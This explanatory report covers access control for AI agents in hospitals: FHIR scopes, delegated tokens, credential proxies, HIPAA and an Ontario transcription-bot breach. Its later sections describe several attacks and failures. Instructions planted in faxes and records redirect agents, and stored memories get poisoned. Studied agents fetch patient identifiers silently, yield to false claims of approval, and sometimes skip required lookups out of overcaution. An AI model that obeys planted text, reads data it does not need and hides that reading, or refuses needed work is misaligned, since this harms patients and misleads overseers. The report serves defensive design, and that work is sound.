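HL7 advises against issuing refresh tokens to backend services because these services can request a new access token whenever they need one. The five-minute limit on access tokens limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but an agent's service account can keep getting new tokens for years, until someone removes its registration.

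How quickly a revoked token stops working depends on the FHIR server. Oracle's *Authorization Framework* presents tokens as a way to check frequently that access hasn't expired or been revoked. A server that checks each token with the authorisation server will reject a revoked one at the next request, but one that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires, which could be most of an hour later. Hospitals should find out which kind of server they have before they need to revoke a token.

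### Scopes for the discharge agent

The letters at the end of a SMART scope stand for create, read, update, delete and search, always in that order. The discharge agent could do its work with these scopes:

```
Read laboratory results
  patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory

Read medicines, allergies and notes
  patient/MedicationRequest.rs
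  patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
  patient/DocumentReference.rs

Draft the potassium order
  patient/MedicationRequest.c

Find a slot, book the visit and confirm the booking
  user/Slot.rs
  patient/Appointment.cr

Read the details of the stay and prepare the claim
  patient/Encounter.rs
  patient/Condition.rs
  patient/Procedure.rs
  patient/Claim.c
```

The first scope covers the potassium result and the kidney tests relevant to the dose, but not observations in other categories, such as blood pressure readings. The slots need a `user/` scope because an empty slot doesn't belong to any patient. The booking scope includes `r` because the connector has to look up the appointment afterwards to confirm it, and permission to write doesn't include permission to read.

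None of these scopes includes `u` (update) or `d` (delete). To add a note to the appointment, the agent would need `patient/Appointment.u`, which would also let it move or cancel the visit.

The order scope, `patient/MedicationRequest.c`, lets an agent create both draft and active prescriptions, because FHIR records the difference in a status field that the scope doesn't restrict. SMART's syntax might allow a restriction such as `?status=draft`, but HL7's example concerns reading, so a hospital would have to test whether its server enforces the restriction when an agent creates an order. If it doesn't, the connector or the EHR has to ensure that the order stays a draft. The claim scope has the same problem, and it works only where the billing software accepts FHIR claims. Elsewhere, the hospital must set an equivalent permission in the billing system itself.

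Support for narrow scopes varies. The first version of SMART had no laboratory-only restriction, and its `.write` permission corresponds to create, update and delete in the current version. Oracle Health implements both the first version and version 2.0. A ballot version of HL7's *US Core SMART Scopes*, which HL7 has since replaced, required US servers to support both the finer restrictions and the broad scopes. Developers may still request `patient/*.cruds` for convenience. This wildcard covers every type of data about the patient that the server offers now or adds later, so a hospital that approves it today may also be approving access to genetic data that the server adds next year.

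An MCP server has its own scopes, separate from those of the FHIR server behind it. When a token lacks a scope, the MCP server should name the missing one, and the client should request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk permissions and adding others as needed. This limits what the first token permits, but later tokens accumulate permissions. By the time an agent prepares a claim, its token may also cover reading the chart and booking visits. And if the server doesn't name the scope it needs at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. A hospital can limit both effects by keeping the published list short and requiring a new authorisation for each task.

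### Whose identity the agent uses

The same scopes can have very different effects depending on whose identity the agent uses. The simplest choice for a developer is a service account, a login that belongs to the agent. It doesn't depend on a clinician being logged in, so it suits overnight monitoring, but it gives every user the agent's access. A ward clerk who can't open psychiatric notes could ask the agent to summarise them, and the FHIR server would allow the request because the agent is authorised to make it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The log also wouldn't show that the clerk had asked.

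With a delegated identity, the agent has only the permissions of the person it acts for, so a clerk gains no extra access by using it. Those permissions can still be too broad, because a hospital physician may be able to open thousands of charts, and an agent with `user/` scopes can open them much faster. According to HL7, a server may also return a successful reply that leaves out results the user has no right to see, so an agent can wrongly conclude that those results don't exist.

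Delegation can obscure who did what. The authorisation server receives both the physician's identity and the client ID, but *App Launch* does not cover auditing. An EHR that records only the physician will show that she drafted an order she may never have seen. An agent that uses her password to operate the screens leaves even less evidence because it has no client ID.

A token that names both the agent and the person avoids that ambiguity. OAuth has an extension for this, called token exchange, in which software trades one token for another that records who is acting for whom. A simplified token for the potassium order might contain:

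```json
{
  "sub": "physician-417",
  "act": { "sub": "discharge-agent" },
  "aud": "https://ehr.example.org/fhir",
  "patient": "123",
  "scope": "patient/MedicationRequest.c",
  "exp": 1796480100
}
```

Here `sub` is the physician, `act` is the software acting for her, `aud` is the only server that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time. The server can then permit only what the physician and the agent may both do. An agent whose policy excludes opioids can't order them, even when acting for a physician who can. SMART leaves the contents of an access token to whoever issues it, so a hospital can't assume that its EHR supports tokens like this one.

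| | Service account | Delegated clinician identity | Token with both identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | Any user can draw on all of the agent's permissions | The agent can have the clinician's full reach, often many patients | Only what both the agent and the clinician may do |
| Accountability | The log shows the agent but not who asked | The log shows the clinician, and the agent only if the EHR records the client ID | The log can show both |
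| When the clinician leaves | Access continues | Access should end with the clinician's account | Access should end with the clinician's account |

A combined token is particularly useful when one agent hands work to another. For example, if the discharge agent passes its own token to a scheduling agent along with the booking, the scheduling agent can prescribe. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none restricts such handovers by default. They ran an attack of this kind on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

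Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover and binds it to the software that receives it. They simulated 2,000 handovers in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised second agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The size of this difference is weak evidence of how much a broker would help a real hospital, because they designed the shared token to allow every action and their company sells a product of this kind. The more useful findings are that each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave the checks out, and that a stolen token still worked for an attacker who could impersonate the software it was bound to.

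### What scopes leave out

An agent can stay within a narrow scope and still cause harm. HL7 gives the example of an application that needs to add blood pressure readings. The scope for this, `patient/Observation.c`, also lets it add any other observation. Similarly, the discharge agent's order scope allows it to order either 40 or 400 milliequivalents of potassium.

Scopes also don't specify why an agent is reading data. A physician needs a potassium result to treat the patient, while billing staff may need it to support a diagnosis on the claim. The scope is identical in both cases, even though the purpose matters under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. Scopes also can't limit access to a selected group of patients, such as the 12 due to go home today. They cover either one patient or all the patients the user or software may see.

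A token also expires at a set time rather than when the agent finishes its task. If the discharge takes four minutes and the token lasts an hour, the agent has 56 minutes of unneeded access.

Attribute-based rules can cover much of this. Such a rule tests facts about the user, the agent, the patient, the request and the current situation each time the agent acts. An invented rule for the potassium order could be:

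```
Permit the agent to create a MedicationRequest only if:
  the order's status is "draft"
  the drug is oral potassium chloride
  the dose is at most 40 milliequivalents
  the patient is on this physician's list today
  the physician opened this discharge task, and it is still open
  the task has touched no other patient's record
```

When the physician closes the task, the rule stops permitting orders, even if the token hasn't expired. The facts the rule depends on have to come from systems that the agent can't edit, such as the admissions list and the orchestrator's record of the task. A purpose that the model writes into its own tool call is worthless as evidence, because planted text could have supplied it.

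The rules depend on those facts being accurate. If a physician covers a colleague's patients overnight and nobody updates the list, the rule blocks a legitimate order. SMART and FHIR provide no standard way to describe such rules, so a hospital has to rely on its EHR's own permission system or put the rules in the connector.

### Separation of duties in finance

Finance departments have long divided certain tasks between people so that no one can complete a fraudulent payment alone. For example, one person enters a supplier's invoice and another releases the money. Likewise, an agent that prepares a claim, a refund or a supplier payment should not have permission to release it.

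Someone misleading an agent is a greater risk than the agent stealing. An invoice might include a false notice that the supplier has changed its bank account. If the agent can update the account details, enter the invoice and release the payment, that notice is enough to send the money to a criminal. If the agent can only enter the invoice, another person can still call the supplier to check the change. Changes to bank details need separate approval because a reviewer who sees a familiar name and a plausible amount may not look at the account number.

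A second agent is a weak substitute for that person. If both agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, the same sentence can mislead both. A fixed program that compares the account number with a verified list would be a more independent check, though it can't determine whether a refund is justified.

Separation of duties is harder to enforce when an agent acts under a person's identity. Suppose a billing clerk asks an agent to prepare a refund under her name, then reviews and releases it herself. If the system treats the agent as a separate employee, the refund passes as the work of two parties, although the clerk controlled both steps. If it counts only the clerk, it blocks her from releasing the refund, even if she reviewed it carefully. For a routine claim, her review may be enough. For a refund or a supplier payment, the person who releases the work should not be the person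 who requested it, and the system can enforce this only if it records who asked the agent to act.

If a hospital lets an agent release refunds under $50, the agent could split a $400 refund into nine smaller ones. The limit should therefore apply to the total for each patient and each day.

### Patients' own agents

Scheduling departments must also handle agents that the hospital neither chose nor registered. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports the view of Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, that health systems must either block such agents or build their own. Blocking them is hard because a patient can give an agent the password to the hospital's patient portal, and the agent can then book through the website. The hospital may notice unusual speed or repeated searches, but an agent that works slowly and avoids repeated searches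 looks much like the patient.

A hospital can recognise an agent reliably only if the agent has a reason to identify itself. SMART already gives agents one way to identify themselves. The developer registers the agent as an application, the patient logs in and approves its scopes, and the agent receives a token with its own client ID. With `patient/Appointment.c`, it can book appointments for this patient but can't access anyone else's. The hospital can limit the agent's bookings, send the patient a confirmation and revoke the agent's access without changing the patient's password. If a hospital refuses to register such agents, patients have a reason to share their passwords instead.

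Developers have to register their applications separately with every hospital, and patients have to log in at each one. The Argonaut Project's *Permission Ticket Architecture* (2026), a draft from an industry group that develops FHIR specifications, proposes a portable ticket instead. In the simplest case described in *SMART Permission Tickets*, a patient proves her identity once to a trusted organisation, which issues a signed ticket to her application. The application then presents the ticket to each hospital, even one where she has no portal account. The hospital checks the signature, confirms that the ticket belongs to that application, and looks for the patient in its own records. It refuses the request unless it finds exactly one match.

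According to *SMART Permission Tickets*, the hospital grants only the requested access that the ticket, the application's eligibility and the hospital's own rules all allow, so a ticket can't extend access beyond hospital policy. A ticket can also restrict access to a range of dates, which SMART's ordinary scopes don't readily do.

The draft doesn't distinguish an AI agent from an application that a person operates. Each hospital, or the network it belongs to, decides whether to admit agents. The draft's sample ticket for patients covers only reading and searching, so the draft would need further work to support booking. A more basic difficulty, which Mandel (2026) raises in *Proposal 007*, is that a valid signature proves which organisation issued a ticket, but not that the organisation checked the patient's identity properly. A careless issuer could give a stranger's agent access to a patient's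 record at every hospital that trusts that issuer.

### Emergency access

Many EHRs restrict certain charts, such as those of hospital staff or psychiatric patients, but let clinicians override the restriction in an emergency. The clinician gives a reason, the EHR opens the chart, and privacy staff review the access afterwards. Hospitals call this "break-glass" access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm.

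An agent should not have its own break-glass permission to override chart restrictions. Break-glass access depends on clinicians knowing that they will have to answer for a false reason. An agent can write a plausible reason for opening any chart, and a sentence about a dying patient planted in the text it reads may be enough to make it do so. It could also override hundreds of restrictions in an hour, more than privacy staff could review in a week.

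When an unconscious patient arrives, an agent might find a dangerous drug in a restricted psychiatric record faster than a physician could. The physician can break the glass (override the restriction in an emergency) with a few clicks, and the EHR can then let the agent read that one chart for a short time under the physician's name. This keeps most of the speed of letting the agent break the glass itself, and it leaves the decision with someone who can see the patient. The agent's access should be read-only and end when the physician's emergency access does.

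Under MCP's rules, software that acts for a user should normally request more access when it is refused for lack of scope. For a restricted chart, the connector should instead stop and tell the physician. Developers have to build this exception into the connector.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Most access tokens work for anyone who has them. An agent that can see its token can leak it, for example because a planted instruction might tell it to include the token in a message. Local MCP servers add to the risk because the protocol has them take their credentials from the environment of the machine they run on, where other code may also be able to read them.

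A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the secrets and adds them to requests on the agent's behalf. For the potassium order, it works like this:

1. The agent sends its request to the proxy with no hospital token attached.
2. The proxy confirms which agent sent the request and which task it belongs to.
3. The proxy checks the request against the hospital's rules.
4. It obtains a token from the EHR's authorisation server, using a private key that only the proxy can read.
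5. It attaches the token, sends the request to the FHIR server, and returns the reply without the token.

An MCP server can act as the intermediary between an agent and the EHR. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it to pass them on. The server must use a separate token for the EHR, so the agent's token for the MCP server does not work at the EHR's FHIR server. If the server passed on the agent's token, the EHR's log could also attribute requests to the wrong software.

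The proxy can also prevent a kind of token theft specific to FHIR. A FHIR record may contain a link to a record on another server. HL7 warns applications not to send their token when following such links, because whoever runs the other server could steal it. A proxy that attaches the token only to requests for the hospital's own server removes this danger, even if the agent follows such a link.

MCP's security guidance describes an attack on proxies that connect many agents to the EHR under one client ID. A physician approves the proxy once, and her browser stores the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the authorisation server finds the stored approval and skips the consent prompt, and the attacker gains access in her name. The proxy can prevent this by asking her to approve each client separately. A hospital that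 registers its agents in advance also prevents the attacker from registering a malicious client.

A proxy keeps an agent from leaking its secrets, but a misled agent can still make any request through the proxy that the rules permit. The proxy also has to be the agent's only route to the EHR. Because the proxy holds the keys for every agent, an attacker who takes it over gains far more than one who steals a single token.

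### The note-taking bot in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, the AI transcription tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, where physicians were discussing seven liver patients. Nobody at the meeting had invited it. The tool recorded the discussion and emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to the 65 people on the recipient list. The information exposed included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, explains how this happened.

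A physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for a hospital meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the recurring invitation. Fifteen months after leaving, he installed the transcription tool Otter.ai on his own device. It found the invitation in his personal calendar and used the link to join the meeting. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the tool as an agent that attended in his place.

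Otter.ai used a valid link, which worked as a credential with no expiry date and remained valid after the physician's reason for having it had ended. Leaving it valid did no visible harm while he ignored the invitations, but it exposed information about seven patients once he connected software that acted on them automatically. A forgotten `offline_access` token or service account could expose far more, because it gives access to the record itself.

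After the breach, the hospital blocked AI transcription tools on its own network, but this would not have prevented the breach because the tool joined through a former employee's personal account. The hospital also asked recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 also appeared to have left the hospital. Some may have left after the meeting, but the number suggests that the problem went beyond one outdated invitation. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have made the request itself.

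The office recommended an audit of how the hospital removes access when staff leave, including their calendar invitations. For agents, the same check would cover refresh tokens, client registrations and any service account the departing person managed. The office also recommended a virtual lobby for every meeting about patients, where the host admits each participant manually. A lobby can stop an uninvited bot even when the invitation list is wrong, if the host checks the names.

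## Controls on what an agent reads

The scopes listed for the discharge agent let it open every note in the patient's chart. Most of those notes are irrelevant to a potassium dose, and some contain text written by people outside the hospital. An agent with valid permissions can therefore read more than its task needs and follow instructions that someone has planted in the text.

### The minimum necessary standard

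HIPAA addresses excessive reading through its minimum necessary standard (section 164.502(b) of the US health privacy regulations, eCFR). When a hospital uses or discloses PHI, or requests it from another organisation that HIPAA covers, it must make "reasonable efforts" to limit the PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The same duty applies to business associates, the contractors that handle PHI on a hospital's behalf.

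The regulation makes six exceptions. The most relevant one here covers disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment. The others cover disclosures to the patient, uses and disclosures the patient has authorised, disclosures to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for enforcement, those that another law requires, and those needed to comply with HIPAA's own rules.

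The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, not a hospital's use of its own records. For internal uses, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets limits by role. The hospital must identify which staff need PHI, which categories they need and under what conditions, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. It may not use an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified doing so. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a hospital's policy may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the whole record as needed, without a review of each use.

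A hospital can therefore probably let a physician's agent read the whole chart to draft a potassium order. The regulation refers to people in the workforce, not software, so a hospital that gives an agent the physician's role is relying on an interpretation of the rule.

The minimum necessary standard applies to preparing the claim, because that is payment rather than treatment. Billing staff need the diagnoses, procedures and dates of this stay, and rarely need a psychiatric note from ten years ago. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, the standard doesn't restrict the data elements that a standard electronic claim requires, but this exemption doesn't cover everything an agent might read while preparing the claim. The discharge agent handles both the dose and the claim, so the hospital should run them as separate tasks with separate sets of readable data. Otherwise, the notes the agent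 read for the dose will still be in the model's context when it prepares the claim.

A hospital also discloses PHI when it sends chart text to another company's language model. Relying on the treatment exception for this disclosure would be risky because the exception applies to health care providers, and a model company isn't one. The hospital's contract with the company can't permit a use of PHI that the hospital itself isn't allowed to make.

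HHS published a revised Privacy Rule in November 2026. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, the rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 and the compliance deadline is 19 July 2027. NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS, summarised the proposed version as adding an exception for disclosures to health plans that coordinate an individual patient's care. Hospitals whose agents send records to insurers should check the final wording before relying on such an exception.

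HIPAA thus gives a hospital little reason to limit what a treatment agent reads. The practical reasons are stronger, because a model can't leak text it never receives or be misled by it.

### Filtering before retrieval

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes a design in which one program, called the reasoning plane, decides what an agent may do and four existing layers of security enforce the decision. The reasoning plane examines each step the agent proposes, taking into account the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents on whose behalf the agent acts, and what the agent has already done in the session. The other four planes control network traffic, identities, the machines on which software runs, and data.

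The deciding program can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when a log entry becomes final. Besides permitting or refusing a step, it can, for example, narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of a tool call, or send the decision to a person.

The most useful point to control what an agent reads is just before retrieval. When the discharge agent requests notes, the deciding program first limits the search, perhaps to the patient's notes from the current hospital stay, so that other notes never leave the record.

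Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing text for patterns such as social security numbers and blocks or masks them. With an agent, this check comes too late, because by the time there is an answer to scan, the chart text has already gone to the model, which may run on another company's computers. The text has also influenced every tool call so far, and a tool call can carry PHI out of the hospital without any of it appearing in the answer. The scan also misses misuse that contains no such pattern, as when an agent adds a diagnosis to a claim because it read a note it had no reason to open.

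The program that decides whether to allow each request keeps a record of the session, so it can enforce rules that a check on single requests could not. For example, it can stop an agent from sending messages outside the hospital once the agent has read restricted notes, even though either action would be acceptable alone.

The evidence for this design is limited because the paper reports tests of the core of the deciding program but leaves testing the full system with a live agent to future work. In those tests, the core took a few microseconds per decision and never let delegated permissions grow. The design blocks an action whenever a required control fails. This is sensible for a payment, but on a ward a fault in the data layer could stop the agent from reading a potassium result, so clinicians would need to be able to look up the result themselves.

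### Redaction, patient-bound queries and search limits

Field redaction removes or shortens fields before a record reaches the model. Health Samurai, which makes a FHIR server, describes an open-source proxy that does this. In its example, the server holds the record of Maria Alvarez, born on 11 March 1974, with her record number and address. The agent receives a record for "M. A.", born in 1974, with the number masked and no address. The server's own copy doesn't change. The company calls this a compensating control and not legal de-identification, because a rare diagnosis with an unusual sequence of dates can still identify a person.

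Full de-identification would make the potassium task impossible. HIPAA's list of 18 kinds of identifier includes every date more precise than a year, and without dates an agent can't tell this morning's potassium result from last month's. HIPAA also defines a "limited data set", which excludes names, contact details and record numbers but can keep dates. The law provides this category for research, public health and health care operations, but its list of excluded fields is a good starting point for a redaction rule in treatment.

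Redaction works poorly on free text, since a note may mention the patient's name, her daughter's phone number and the street where she fell. It also removes the patient's name, which helps people catch errors. A physician who approves the potassium order needs to see that name in full, so the connector should show it on the approval screen but keep it from the model.

A patient-bound query takes the patient from the open session, as the narrow booking tool does. This restriction can fail because some FHIR servers ignore search parameters they don't recognise. If a developer misspells `patient` and the server ignores it, a request for one patient's potassium results becomes a request for everyone's. Health Samurai wants servers to reject or report unknown parameters, because "a widened query on a patient record is a disclosure." A connector can request this with the header `Prefer: handling=strict`,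 but a server may not honour it, so the connector should also check that every record it receives belongs to the right patient. A token limited to that patient adds further protection.

Limits on bulk search cap the number of patients per task and the number of results per request. They restrict requests that a rate limit would allow, such as a single broad query that would return thousands of charts. But a cap can be dangerous if it shortens a list without notifying the agent. For example, many heart failure patients take spironolactone, which raises potassium. If the cap cuts that drug from the medication list, the agent may draft a dose that a pharmacist would question. The connector must either flag incomplete lists to the agent or exempt short, safety-critical lists from the cap.

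| Control | In the potassium task | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Field redaction | Hides the name, record number and address, but keeps dates and results | Names in notes, and clinical details the task doesn't need |
| Patient-bound query | Returns only this patient's records | Unrelated notes about this patient |
| Limit on bulk search | Allows one patient and a few results per test | Slow reading of one entire chart |

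Under all three controls, the agent can still read this patient's old psychiatric notes. To prevent that, the hospital has to decide in advance which records the task requires. For the potassium order, those might be recent potassium and kidney results, current medicines, allergies and notes from this stay. For some patients the agent will need more, such as an earlier note about a bad reaction to potassium tablets, so the physician should be able to add records for a single task.

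### Access that leaves no trace in the answer

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often agents looked up patients' identities unnecessarily, and whether anyone could tell from the answer that they had done so. They created 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the identifiers with invented values that a program could search for later. Each agent had three tools. One returned laboratory results and another returned other clinical information, both without identifiers. The third returned ten identifiers, including the patient's name, address and social security number. According to its description, agents should call it only when a task explicitly required identifiers.

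Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four included a request for an identifier, such as a record number or a date of birth.

The researchers gave the agents four different sets of instructions:

- An adversarial prompt told the agent to gather everything it could with every tool.
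- A baseline prompt described a diagnostic assistant and contained no privacy policy.
- A short privacy instruction told the agent to access identifiers only when strictly necessary.
- A formal policy, based on the minimum necessary standard, designated the identity tool as restricted.

The requests were also phrased in seven ways. One was plain. In the other six, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy rules, told it to fetch the full chart first, or falsely claimed that someone had approved every tool call.

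Each round had 14,000 trials on the clinical tasks and 8,000 on the identity tasks. Three models went through five rounds with different wordings, and two went through one, for a total of 374,000 trials. The table covers the clinical tasks in the original wording and leaves out the adversarial prompt. "Silent access" means the agent called the identity tool but included none of the identifiers in its answer.

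| Model | Unneeded calls to the identity tool | Silent access | Silent access under the formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% of trials | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the adversarial prompt, GPT-5.5 called the identity tool in 20.9% of trials, nearly always silently. Claude Opus 4.8 still never called it.

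Monitoring the answers would have missed much of this. Three models made unneeded calls under the formal policy, and the identifiers were absent from the answer after 48% to 93% of those calls. This is because a good answer about kidney function doesn't need to mention a social security number, even if the agent has read it. A hospital has to check the log of tool calls to know what its agents read.

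When the user made a plain request, either written privacy instruction reduced silent access to zero. But when the user falsely claimed that all tool calls had approval, the three weaker models called the identity tool in 43% to 76% of trials (averaged over all prompts except the adversarial one), compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for plain requests. Under the formal policy, all remaining silent access followed a false claim of approval or an instruction to override the rules or fetch the full chart. A policy that exists only in a prompt therefore depends on the model giving it more weight than the user's latest message.

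Prompts can also make an agent too cautious. With the short privacy instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identity lookups that its tasks required. In a hospital, an agent that skips such a lookup might fail to confirm a patient's date of birth.

The unneeded access did not clearly improve the agent's answers. A grading model scored them for completeness on a four-point scale, and the average scores were about the same whether or not the agent had looked up the patient's identity. The grading was imprecise, so it could have missed a small improvement.

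Lee and colleagues then tested a gate that checks each call before the tool runs. They used 5,188 identity calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy, of which 1,356 were unneeded. When DeepSeek judged its own calls, it let through 12 unneeded ones and blocked 48 that the task required. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside judge, let through no unneeded calls and blocked 22 required ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes.

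The fixed rule was bound to score perfectly, because it used the same labels the researchers used to mark the calls. Receiving the same criterion in words also helped the two models. The fixed rule is still the most useful result for a hospital, which often knows what type of task an agent is doing. For example, the discharge agent drafts a potassium order because a physician asked it to prepare a discharge, so the connector can remove the identity tool from the agent's list for that step. A model needs to judge the call only when the purpose must be inferred from free text.

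Real charts are messier than these records because clinical notes contain names and phone numbers that no separate tool can withhold. The comparison between models is tentative because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each ran only once, with different reasoning settings. All the pressure in the study came from the user's message, and the researchers did not test instructions planted in the records.

### How text in a record redirects an agent

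Security researchers distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user types the harmful instruction, from indirect injection, in which the agent finds it in material it reads. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* illustrates the direct kind with a user who tells a system to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. Indirect injection is harder to control because the attacker doesn't need an account. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place text where the agent will look, such as in an email, a document or a database record.

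Suppose an insurer's letter arrives by fax and a clerk attaches it to the chart. Software converts the scan to text, or the model reads the image directly. While preparing the claim, the discharge agent fetches the letter, and the orchestrator adds it to the same input as the physician's request and the hospital's rules. If the letter includes a request for the patient's complete record, the model may treat that request as part of its task. If so, it writes a tool call to send the record, and the call passes the permission check because the agent's token is valid.

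A clerk reading a fax may not see an instruction hidden in it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, metadata, blank space and invisible characters among the places where an attacker can hide one. A connector can strip metadata and invisible characters from a document before the model reads it, but this doesn't remove an instruction written in visible, plain English.

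Planted text can also persist, because some agents save notes for later sessions and a false entry from one visit can affect the next. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested two small models and found that the attack's success depended heavily on how many stored entries the agent retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three relevant entries and 38% when it retrieved ten. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from zero to 27%. Attacks also became much harder once the memory already held genuine entries. The results suggest that limiting how much an agent reads, which protects the patient's privacy, also protects the agent from planted text.

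### How often injection works

Prompt injection has often succeeded in medical tests. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated dialogues between patients and commercial models. Injected text led the models to give unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials. The rate was 91.7% in the scenarios with the greatest potential for harm, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy. The models were only giving advice, so a person would still have had to act on it.

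An attack's success rate doesn't measure how badly it would harm patients, so *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, counts severe clinical harm separately. Across 13 models, a larger share of failures were moderate when the attack instructions were in retrieved documents than when they were in the user's message, so the success rate alone would exaggerate the severe harm from text planted in documents.

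Outside medicine, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) put instructions into the kinds of document that industrial companies process. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials overall and in 62.8% of the trials on purchasing, which hospitals also do. Attacks meant to make the model falsify its output worked best in every type of task, with success rates from 74% in purchasing to 97% in predictive maintenance. This is worrying for hospitals because an order with a false value can still pass every format check.

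The person using the agent may never notice a successful attack. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) separated successful attacks that were visible in the agent's final response from those that were not. In the hidden attacks, the agent carried out the planted instruction and then returned to the user's task. The researchers also built an attack that encourages this pattern. A physician therefore can't tell from a normal discharge summary whether the agent did only what was asked, just as an answer without identifiers doesn't rule out that the agent read them.

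Text that an agent reads can lead it to influence a user's choices without taking any forbidden action. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outside provider could write only the text about its own product. That text directed the agent to promote the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the product more often than they did after neutral text, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. The provider gained no permissions, never saw the users' data and did not alter the facts about the products.

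A medical supplier's brochure could influence a purchasing agent in the same way, although simulated shoppers are not hospital staff. An insurer's letter could also steer an agent towards a cheaper treatment. Permission checks wouldn't catch either case, because the agent stays within its permissions.

These rates show that a hospital can't rely on the model to ignore attacks in what it reads. They don't predict how often an attack would succeed in a working hospital, because the researchers chose the attacks and each study defined success differently.

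### Labelling untrusted text

The simplest defence is to label text by its source. The connector puts markers around each document, states where the document came from, and tells the model to treat everything between the markers as information and never as a command. It must also remove any copies of the markers from the document, or an attacker could fake the end of the untrusted text.

Labelling takes little effort, but it works only if the model follows the labels. As Health Samurai writes, "A prompt is a request, not a control." *Accessed, never disclosed* supports this view, finding that a false claim of approval was enough to get past a formal policy.

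Some systems add a detector, usually a second model or a list of patterns, to flag suspicious passages before the agent reads them. The detector doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, but it has to recognise the attack. *The Model Knows Better* found that false statements phrased like ordinary clinical remarks can get through. Output checks can also miss attacks. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that injected text can still influence a model's decisions when the system requires a specific phrase or format in its output.

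Labels become more reliable when ordinary code acts on them. The connector can record that a session has read outside text and then withdraw every tool that sends or changes anything, a rule the model can't override. This is inconvenient, though, because a discharge agent that has read one faxed letter could no longer book the follow-up visit. The hospital can have the physician confirm the booking, or pass it to a new session that receives only the approved details.

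### Separating reading from acting

A stronger defence uses one component to read untrusted text and another to choose the actions. The Five-Plane paper summarises one such design, CaMeL. CaMeL derives the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so nothing in a document can add a step or change the order. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go.

For an insurer's letter, the process could work like this:

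1. The physician or a billing clerk asks the agent to find out why the insurer refused a claim.
2. A planning model, which never sees the letter, writes the steps: fetch the letter, extract the reason, draft a reply.
3. A reading model with no tools receives the letter and fills in a fixed form.
4. Ordinary code checks the form and rejects any value outside the permitted list.
5. The connector carries out the remaining steps with the checked values.

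The form might contain only these fields:

```json
{
  "document_type": "insurer_letter",
  "decision": "refused",
  "reason": "missing_documentation",
  "reply_by": "2026-12-28"
}
```

An instruction in the letter can corrupt these values but can't create a new tool call. A free-text field called "summary" would weaken the protection, because the planning model might then read the attacker's words.

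This separation can work even if the reading model follows the instruction, but it still depends on whether that model extracts the facts correctly. Important values should therefore come from a more reliable source. For example, the potassium level should come from the laboratory result, never from a letter that quotes it.

Separation modestly reduced task completion in the published tests. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. The reduction may be greater in hospitals, where the next step often depends on what a document says. If a physician asks an agent to follow the recommendations in a cardiologist's letter, the letter has to influence the plan. In that case, the agent can propose the steps as drafts for the physician to compare with the letter.

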